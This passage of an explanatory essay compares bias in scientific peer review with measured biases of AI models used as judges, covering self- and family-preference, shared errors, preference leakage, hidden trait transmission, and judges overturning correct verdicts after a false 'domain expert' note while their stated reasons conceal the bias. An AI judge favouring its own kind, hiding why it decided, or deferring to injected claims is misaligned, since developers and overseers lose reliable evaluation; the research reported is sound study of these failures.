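| Average (0) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Weak (−1) | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| All applications | 2.3 | 10.6 | 26.6 |

The unbiased expert recommends more than four times as many applications as the unrelated reviewer because she can recognise the good ones, so a higher success rate for related applicants doesn't prove bias. Weak applications are better evidence, because expertise lowers their chances of being mistaken for good ones, while bias raises their chances of being recommended. To tell expertise from bias, a researcher has to know how good each application was.

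Quality is hard to measure for applications that the NIH rejected. But its main grants require so much preliminary evidence that scientists often apply with nearly complete research and publish it even if they get no money. Li therefore matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications to later articles by the same applicant on the same subject. She counted only articles published too soon after the review for the grant to have funded them, and measured quality by their citations.

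Li classed an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get cited more, so related applicants may be better in ways that the quality measure misses. Li therefore compared applicants related to permanent members of NIH committees, who serve for four years and have more influence, with applicants related to temporary members. Suppose two permanent members of a committee have cited one applicant and two temporary members have cited another. The two applicants should be about equally good, but the first is related to more influential reviewers. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* confirms that such applicants were statistically similar in quality.

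Li found that committees favoured related applicants but were also better at telling good applications from bad among them. In the 2013 draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality. (Teplitskiy and colleagues give 2.2 per cent for the published version.) The correlation used in the draft to measure how well committees told good applications from bad was over 50 per cent higher when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area.

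The two effects work in opposite directions, and the draft estimates the net result. If committees had treated applicants related to influential members as if they were unrelated, the research the NIH supported would have been 2 to 3 per cent worse, judged by later publications and citations. This small margin is the closest thing to a measurement of the trade-off between expertise and independence. The published abstract states only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

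Li's design compares having an influential related member with having a less influential one, so it provides less evidence about what would happen if a committee contained no specialists at all. The NIH destroys individual members' scores after each meeting, so Li could see only the whole committee's decision, not whether the related member spoke up for the applicant or persuaded the others with a good argument.

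### Closer experts can be harsher

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in an experiment. A US medical school let them redesign a competition for early ideas about endocrine disease. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the university, some who had published on the disease and some with no connection to it, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities, and evaluators didn't know who else was judging. Each evaluator scored a proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

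A librarian coded each proposal with the standard subject headings that medical databases use. The researchers then compared these with the headings on each evaluator's own publications to measure the intellectual distance between them. Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. On the subject-heading measure, the most distant evaluators gave scores about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones, after adjusting for each evaluator's strictness and each proposal's quality. Because the assignment was random, the distance must have caused the difference.

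Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores to proposals close to their own work because they see more of the flaws. It may be that any good scientist can see an idea's merits, but only someone who has tried something similar can see its practical flaws. The team looked for signs that experts were marking down rivals and found none. Scores rose steadily with distance from the evaluator's expertise, with no extra penalty for the closest proposals, and the pattern was similar across evaluators of different seniority.

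Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which combined subject headings that earlier papers had rarely or never put together. Outsiders penalized novelty as much as experts did. However, all the evaluators came from one medical school, so the outsiders may have shared much of the experts' training. Highly novel proposals may also be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues didn't observe how any of the ideas turned out, so they can't rule that out, or say whether experts were in general too harsh or outsiders too generous.

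### Why the results differ

| Study | What counts as close | Reviewers knew the author? | What they judged | Effect of closeness on scores or success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Reviewer has cited the applicant | Yes | Nearly finished research, for a grant | Higher |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Similar subject headings | No | Short proposals of new ideas | Lower |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Steps in the co-author network | Yes | Finished manuscripts | Higher |

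The most obvious difference is that Boudreau and colleagues hid the authors' names, so evaluators could not favour their friends. That would explain all three results if personal ties raise scores and closeness of topic lowers them. But Teplitskiy and colleagues note that experiments that hid authors' names have rarely found even small effects on reviews, which counts against friendship as the only explanation.

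The measures of closeness also differ. A scientist who cites or publishes with someone probably finds that person's approach useful, but two scientists whose papers share subject headings might agree or might have spent years attacking each other's methods. Boudreau and colleagues may therefore have grouped allies with opponents. If so, their experiment shows that knowing a topic makes reviewers more critical, but provides little evidence on whether reviewers are more lenient toward their own school.

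The type of proposal mattered too. A six-page sketch of a new idea has many gaps for an expert to find, whereas an NIH application usually comes with strong preliminary results, which an expert can appreciate better than an outsider can. NIH committee members may also want more money for their area, since a well-funded field helps everyone in it. The researchers at the medical school scored the proposals alone, so they had no discussion in which to defend their field. Self-interest could instead make reviewers harsher if they expected a grant to someone else in their field to come at the expense of their own.

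Some of the conflict disappears when we separate reviewers' average scores from their ability to rank proposals. Li's committees favoured related applicants but distinguished between them better. Boudreau and colleagues' experts gave lower scores, and there were signs that they too distinguished better, especially among the best proposals. Uniform strictness does harm only when some proposals go to specialists and others don't. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores instead of the full group's average, a typical proposal moved by more than 30 places out of 150.

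Strictness doesn't protect against a blind spot that the reviewer shares with the author, and it can make the review look more independent than it is.

### Newer evidence

Recent research suggests that reviewers' ties to authors explain little of the disagreement between reviewers. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) examined ratings on H1 Connect, a service where experts rate already published papers. Measures of bias, including whether the judge and author shared an affiliation, explained little of the variation in ratings.

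Ties can still decide the outcome for particular papers, even if they barely affect the statistics for the whole journal. Suppose, using the *PLOS ONE* figures, that 7 per cent of reviewers are co-authors of the person they are reviewing and add 0.42 points to her score. The bonus is worth about half a standard deviation to each author who gets it, but it accounts for only 0.07 × 0.93 × 0.42², or about 0.011, of a total variance of 0.74, which is less than 2 per cent.

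*Bias at the Borderline* (2026) is about status instead of closeness. It used the public records of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers score each paper and the organisers then decide which to accept. Among borderline papers with equal scores, those with no author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The difference arose in the organisers' decisions, as Kwak's argument about proxies in hard cases would predict, and there was no reliable gap in the reviewers' scores. But the effect is small, and the organisers may have used real information not reflected in the scores.

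Reviewers can also influence one another. In the experiments in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators saw the scores that others had given to the same project and could then revise their own. They were no more swayed by people in their own field than by those in distant ones, but they were more likely to lower a score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a favourable one. Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, similarly found that editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer when reviewers' differing viewpoints make them unsure about a paper. If critics carry that much weight, one reviewer from a hostile school can block a paper that reviewers from a friendly school support.

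None of these studies varies a personal tie while holding everything else fixed. *Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a design for doing this in a simulation with language models as reviewers. Each reviewer scores the same paper without knowing the author, then with information about her, and then with the reviewer's relationship to her described too. Comparing the scores separates the effect of the author's identity from the effect of the tie. Human reviewers would remember the paper, so an experiment on them would have to assign the three versions to different people at random. A simulation can't replace that experiment, because a model may only reproduce what people have written about favouritism.

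### Citations as a yardstick

Li's conclusion that expertise outweighs bias depends on citations being a fair measure of quality, which they may not be if a whole field shares the same favourites. Suppose a field has 900 scientists in one school and 100 in another, and a good paper is cited by one in ten members of its author's own school and by nobody else. Two equally good papers, one from each school, will then get 90 and 10 citations. A committee that prefers the larger school will seem to be good at judging quality, and some of its prejudice would count as information about quality in Li's calculation.

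Publication has the same problem. An applicant's articles reach the databases only after journal reviewers have approved them, and those reviewers may come from the same circles as the committee. Li also compares applicants at the same meeting, which can show that one applicant has more influential admirers than another, but not that the entire committee undervalues an approach none of its members uses. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that prominent scientists train more students and have more collaborators, which makes their schools larger. An editor who chooses reviewers for expertise alone will therefore tend to send a prominent scientist's papers to members of that scientist's school, and an obscure scientist's papers to members of other schools.

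Even without shared favourites, citations are a blunt measure of quality. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and his colleagues found that among the top fifth of NIH grants, a project's rank barely predicted how often other scientists would cite it, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers*. Reviewers could still distinguish very good projects from those in the bottom half. They may be unable to make finer distinctions, or citations may not reflect them. Either way, a difference of 2 or 3 per cent in the quality of NIH-funded work is close to the limit of what citations can measure.

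Li has also described harms that her data leave out, because research that nobody did has no citations to count. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field would put as much effort into her work or her application. She told the American Economic Association that students from minority groups or rural institutions might decide not to enter a field that looks like a club.

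Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, estimated some of this missing work by studying the fields of eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Since the timing of such a death has little to do with the state of the field, the death probably caused the changes that followed. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the scientist published markedly more. The working-paper version covers 452 such scientists and puts the average increase at 8.6 per cent. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

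The deaths may have affected more than peer review, by freeing money, posts and attention. The study also doesn't show that the stars or their allies had rejected anyone's papers. In the published version, Azoulay and colleagues write that outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge the leaders of a field while the star was alive. In the working paper, they add that outsiders entered only the fields that were less hostile to foreign ideas, which suggests that a strong enough school could keep them out even after its leader had died.

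## Measurements of AI judges: shared training and shared errors

Researchers can often evaluate AI judges more reliably than citations allow them to evaluate scientific reviewers, because they can ask dozens of models questions with known answers and see which mistakes a judge misses.

An AI judge may overrate a model that resembles it, which can lead a developer to pick the wrong model. The judge may also share the model's mistakes and so fail to notice them. This does harm even when the ranking is right, because a judge with a common misconception will overrate every model that has it.

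### How researchers measure similarity

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. They subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the largest value that the difference could take:

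similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The score is 0 if the models agree as often as two unrelated models with the same accuracies would, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they agree less often than chance.

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right, and they give the same answer on 80 per cent of all the questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the questions and both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. With three wrong options, they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time, which adds 1.3 per cent. The expected agreement is therefore 65.3 per cent, and the similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

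The example assumes that each model gives its answer a probability of 100%. The full measure uses the probability that a model gives to every option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two options count as similar even if they choose differently. An older measure recorded only whether each model was right or wrong, so it would have given a perfect similarity score to two models that always gave different wrong answers.

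Even the newer measure can't show how many errors two models share, because it counts agreement on right answers too. In the example, the score of 0.42 fits both of these invented pairs, each of which answered 100 questions:

| | Both right | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Pair B | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose one model in each pair grades the other's answers by comparing them with its own. In pair A, the judge marks 10 of the other model's 20 mistakes as correct. In pair B, it catches all 20. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This measure does separate the two pairs, since the rate is 100 per cent in pair A and zero in pair B.

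### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges are more generous to models like themselves. They had 39 models answer each of 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how much it resembled each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

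Every judge gave higher marks to the models that resembled it more, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Accurate judges resemble accurate models, which deserve high marks, so part of the 0.84 correlation is not due to favouritism. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was generally weaker for larger judges but statistically significant for all nine.

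Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, they would have to make a model less like its judge without making it worse, and how to do that is an open problem. They also measured similarity on the same questions that the judges graded, so a mistake shared by a judge and a model would raise both their similarity and the model's mark. The result may therefore reflect shared mistakes more than a preference for a familiar style.

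Kim and colleagues examined how such mistakes distort scores by treating one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 50 right, including 45 of the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of them. The judge therefore counts 45 + 9 = 54 correct answers, four too many. A stronger model gets 95 right, including 78 of the judge's 80, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on two questions. The judge counts only 78 + 2 = 80 correct answers, 15 too few, because it marks the model wrong on the 17 questions that the model got right and the judge got wrong.

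Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A developer who uses an older model to grade a new one may therefore miss some of the improvement.

### Family preference

The models compared in these tests might really have differed in quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated quality from favouritism by having every judge assess the same answers. They used four families of models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), all open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the models' internal numbers. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed an answer it had written itself.

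All the judges tended to like Qwen's answers and dislike Yi's. This distorts any measure of family preference based on how much more often a judge picks its own family's answers than other families'. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge showed no favouritism. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each family won, counting ties as half.

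| Family | With its own family's judge | Average with the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

(Awuni and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.) The Yi judge chose Yi's answers slightly less than half the time, but still far more often than the other judges did. The average family preference was 6.7 points. On one public leaderboard, neighbouring models in the top ten were usually about one point apart. That leaderboard measures something slightly different, but a judge's family could clearly matter in a close contest.

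Answer quality doesn't seem to explain the difference. Awuni and colleagues had people label 400 of the comparisons without knowing which model had written which answer, and used the 266 on which two labellers agreed. The estimated family preference barely changed when they took these human verdicts into account. But the labellers agreed only about two-thirds of the time, so they may have missed small differences in quality.

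A better explanation may be that judges favour text they can easily predict. A language model can compute probabilities for text that another model wrote. On average, the judges gave each fragment of their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to fragments from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added these probabilities to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the model's scale.

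This doesn't mean that predictability causes 61 per cent of the preference. Shared training might make the judge both better at predicting an answer and more likely to prefer it, without either causing the other. Awuni and colleagues say a proper test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

The judges also changed their verdicts in 55 per cent of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which removed any family preference in them. The preference was about 21 points among comparisons in which the judge kept its verdict, but those comparisons are an unrepresentative subset. The study also left out closed commercial models and tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

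Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found similar patterns in models that describe images. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 pictures and scored all the captions, including their own. After adjusting for the quality of each model's captions and how generously each judge scored, the researchers found that all twelve favoured their own captions. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described a beekeeper and beehives in a picture that contained neither. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks.

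The adjusted scores measure how far a judge stood out from the other eleven, but not how many points it added. Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies. They couldn't tell whether the preference came from shared training data or similar design, because companies don't publish enough about their models.

### How much self-preference is ordinary error

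Many earlier studies had reported that judges prefer their own answers. The better ones looked only at questions where the judge's answer was wrong and the competing answer was right, so that a vote for itself had to be a mistake. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argued that this isn't enough, because a question the judge got wrong is probably hard for it, and it may be bad at grading anybody's answer to that question. Some of its votes for itself could then be little better than guesses.

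Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge again compared it with the right answer, but now neither answer was its own. The researchers subtracted the rate at which the judge voted for the other model's wrong answer from the rate at which it voted for its own, and treated only the excess as self-preference. The table gives some of their results, as the average percentage chance that the judge voted for the wrong or worse answer.

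| Judge and task | Its own wrong answer | Other models' wrong answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, general knowledge | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

The small Qwen model was as likely to choose another model's wrong answer as its own, give or take three points. GPT-4 judged its own summaries more harshly than others'.

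Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in particular models and tasks. Larger models, particularly those in the Qwen family, tended to keep more of it, and it was clearer in general knowledge and following instructions than in mathematics.

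The average understates the remaining problem for some judges. Roytburg and colleagues counted a drop in a judge's excess to below zero as a reduction of more than 100 per cent, which offset cases where a clear preference remained. In mathematics, the average reduction was 99 per cent and seven of the 11 models ended at or below zero, but the largest Qwen model still had an excess of 20 points. That figure is imprecise because the model got only 20 questions wrong.

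The baseline might also have removed some family preference. The substitute answers came from other models in the experiments, many of which belonged to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. If a Qwen judge overrates other Qwen models' wrong answers as much as its own, subtracting one score from the other hides the bias towards both. This may be why Roytburg and colleagues found little self-preference in many tests, while Awuni and colleagues found family preference in all four families.

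Mathematics problems have known answers, but for tasks such as translation the researchers relied on other language models to decide which answer was better. Those models might make the same errors as the judges, which would make the measurements less reliable.

Even if all the votes for wrong answers were ordinary error, the judges would still be poor overseers. A judge that gives another model's wrong answer a 51 per cent chance of winning is missing about half the errors on the questions it finds hard, even though it isn't favouring its own answers. A developer could correct for self-preference by using a different model as the judge, but that won't help with errors the new judge makes too.

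### Errors shared across companies

Models from different companies make many of the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

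Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had never met might also pick the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

Two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often, by two percentage points in the smaller set of models and seven in the larger. Shared architecture (the basic design of the model) added about eight points in the larger set. Models with no known connection could also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of those.

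Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company and model size. Goel and colleagues found the same trend by a different method. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

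Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges. Each judge had to pick which of two answers the dataset labelled as better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated. At that accuracy, when one judge is wrong about an item, another is also wrong about it roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were unrelated.

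Ten weaker open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21. Even so, the researchers estimated that the ten together supplied only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07, so a weaker judge might notice an error that a stronger one misses. But the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time and would raise many false alarms.

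Some of the agreement among the strongest judges may come from mistakes in the labels. Suppose 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 3 per cent of the items. Each judge then appears about 92 per cent accurate, and the correlation between their apparent errors is about 0.59, even though their real mistakes are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing some labels at random hardly changed the correlation. But that result is for the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

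On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the three leading judges matched the labels only 71 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Wrong labels alone could explain that only if they were very common. The judges might share a standard of safety that differs from the labellers', in which case it is debatable which side is wrong.

Nobody has established why the errors are so similar. The judges may have learned the same mistakes from the same web text, but Hossain and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether judges from the same model family make more similar errors than judges from different families. Their errors were more similar on one dataset and less similar on another. Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the error correlation fell slightly. That training was brief, so the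 result is weak evidence about the effects of the much longer training that companies use.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge. The study lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading of the instructions and a reluctance to give top marks, but its data can't show which of them were responsible. Disagreement among the human raters could also have contributed.

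### Training on another model's output

A model fine-tuned on another model's answers comes to write like that model. This creates a problem if the model that wrote the answers later serves as the judge.

Suppose a developer has model A write thousands of answers, trains model B on them, and then asks A whether B is better than a rival trained on answers by people. A may choose B partly because B writes like A. The developer would probably conclude that the training had worked. A rule against models judging their own output wouldn't prevent this bias, because A didn't write B's answers.

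*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that AI judges favour student models trained on samples from a model related to the judge. The two could be the same model, one could be derived from the other, or both could belong to the same family. The effect appeared across several models and tests, and the paper concludes that it is harder to detect than the biases previously found in AI judges.

Koyama and colleagues found a possible example among the image-describing models. LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to two of its successors. One had reused a component of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data, and the other had learned partly from descriptions written by a later model in the line. The researchers think this shared material probably explains the preference, but they didn't test that by training models with and without it.

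A student model can apparently pick up a trait even from training data that don't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too, giving answers such as "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models, and researchers also found it in smaller open-weight models.

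If an obsession with cats can pass through lists of numbers, deleting every mention of an unwanted preference from the training data may not remove it. But it isn't clear how general the effect is. As its title implies, the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If so, the effect may not occur when a developer retrains the whole model. This is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

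Models can also learn from another model's labels, meaning its answers to questions. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had been trained for each task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when the two had made different mistakes beforehand. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

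To see where the improvement came from, the researchers also trained each larger model on the correct answers, to estimate the best it could do alone. On questions that this version still got wrong but the small model got right, the larger model trained on the small model's labels was right 42 per cent of the time. If the small model had made the same errors, its labels could not have taught the larger model those answers.

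## Which human channels of capture have a counterpart in AI judges

Common training has an obvious counterpart in AI judges, which share many errors with the models they judge. A bank examiner may also side with a bank because she feels at home among bankers, looks up to them or has to face them again next week, and these motives have no obvious equivalent in a language model. Researchers can still test whether a model behaves as if it had them by changing a label, a credential or the course of a conversation, keeping the work being judged the same, and checking whether the verdict changes.

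### Identity

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues thought instead that judges preferred text they found easy to predict. A year later, Saraf and colleagues labelled blog posts with model names. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. Model names carry reputations as well as identities, so the experiment couldn't show how a judge responds when told only that a piece of work is its own.

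Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to isolate that. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and had each model pick the 20 it found most useful for a story, 30 times over. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no prose, so a judge couldn't respond to its own phrasing. Their choices still differed enough that a simple program could tell which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

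Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Much of this reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points above everyone else's, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. Two judges gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. When Chae and colleagues excluded those two and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the judges' average preference for their own selections fell to 0.003 points.

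The next experiment paired one of a judge's own selections with one from another model that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge saw each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, while who had really made the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points.

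On average across the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with unlabelled ones, and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so the "other" label accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two. This split is less certain than the gap itself, because Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels. That suggests that adding any label may affect scores, and the experiment had no neutral label to measure such an effect.

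Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, along with the scores for novelty and excitement. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, whereas simple loyalty would have raised every score.

### Familiar style or group loyalty

When the work being judged is ordinary writing, judges favour their own even without labels. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

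bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

where rank 1 is best. A judge that puts its own answer second when the others put it fourth on average has a bias of two places. Because everyone is ranking the same answer, a model doesn't look biased merely for writing well.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest bias, at 0.32 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol the largest, at 2.94. A model has little room to favour itself if the other judges already rank its answers near the top. The published figures imply that they ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias of 0.97, though below average, was close to the largest it could have shown.

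On 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with each author's name attached. Average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the obvious precaution of hiding the names would not have reduced bias in this study.

If the bias came from loyalty to their own kind, showing judges the names should have made it worse. The judges might not have recognized their own names, since a model's training text mostly predates its release. That could also explain why this result differs from Chae's, where the label explicitly identified the work as the judge's own. But it can't explain why judges preferred their own answers when no names were shown.

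Ansari and colleagues think the judges were responding to features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning. The story experiment fits this explanation, because the preference disappeared once the prose was removed. So does the finding that judges give higher probabilities to text from their own family of models. But a model that favors a certain drug for a condition will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging, whatever the style. Only doctors could detect such a shared blind spot, and their review of the answers is unfinished.

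The human counterpart of this blind preference is an examiner who finds a bank's risk report convincing because it uses the terms she was taught. This is closer to cognitive capture than to cultural capture.

The label effect looks more like the experiments in which strangers favour one another after researchers sort them into arbitrary groups. Tajfel argued that they do so because people value belonging to a group. Nothing in the label experiments shows that a model does, so calling its behaviour group loyalty is an analogy. The model may have learned from human writing that people speak well of their own work, or it may have picked up the habit in fine-tuning.

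### Status

People defer to credentials, and several AI judges do too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented author descriptions to pairs of answers, then swapped the descriptions. GPT-4o chose an answer 18 percentage points more often when it was attributed to an "expert" than when its source was "unknown". The difference was seven points when the label was "human" instead of "expert".

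Labelling authors as educated or uneducated had a larger effect on some judges. When the judges compared short pieces of creative writing, the difference was 74 points for Qwen3-235B and 8 points for GPT-4o. The labels "male" and "female" had little consistent effect, so these judges weren't reacting to every description of a person.

The judges also wrote short reasons for their choices, but these rarely mentioned the labels. For the creative writing, an average of 2 per cent did, across all the kinds of label. Kwak argued that people can't easily tell when a belief has come from somebody's status, and a judge's stated reasons seem no better at showing this. A developer who looked for the bias in those reasons would miss most of it.

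These six judges are now old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They told the judges that most people preferred the worse answer, or that a famous model had written it. Neither claim biased any of the five, though they counted a judge as biased only if it went wrong on clearly more than 5 in 100 prompts beyond chance.

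The same study included eight decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Five of them were biased towards the supposed majority and three towards the famous name, but they tended to mark down answers with citations. When the researchers added an invented citation to the worse answer, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent, and when they added one to the better answer, it fell to 41 per cent. Some of the citations were implausible, so marking down those answers might have been sensible, but a test with real citations would be needed to find out.

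The clearest case of deference comes from judges that could check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges the full record of another AI system's work, along with tools to run code, search databases and inspect files. They then added a false note saying that a "domain expert" had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note led judges to reverse up to 40 per cent of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved as required but still failed the work.

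The note had the most effect when it was attributed to an expert and the least when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge. The effect also grew steadily as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". A note that named a source but contained no claim had no more effect than irrelevant text of the same length. Even an offhand remark by someone who admitted only skimming the work reversed about a tenth of correct verdicts.

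Most studies of regulators can't separate deference to status from dependence on information. Beim thought that examiners gave way to bankers because they needed the bankers' insight. In about 70 per cent of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in Brown's study, the judge reached the right conclusion in its own words and then dropped it, so it already had the information it needed. However, three models classified the reversals by majority vote, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was classifying some of its own.

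Deferring isn't always a mistake. Brown and colleagues wrote each note to contradict the judge, so the note was true whenever the judge had been wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overturned 18 per cent of the correct verdicts and corrected 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If the judge is right a share a of the time, the note does more good than harm only when

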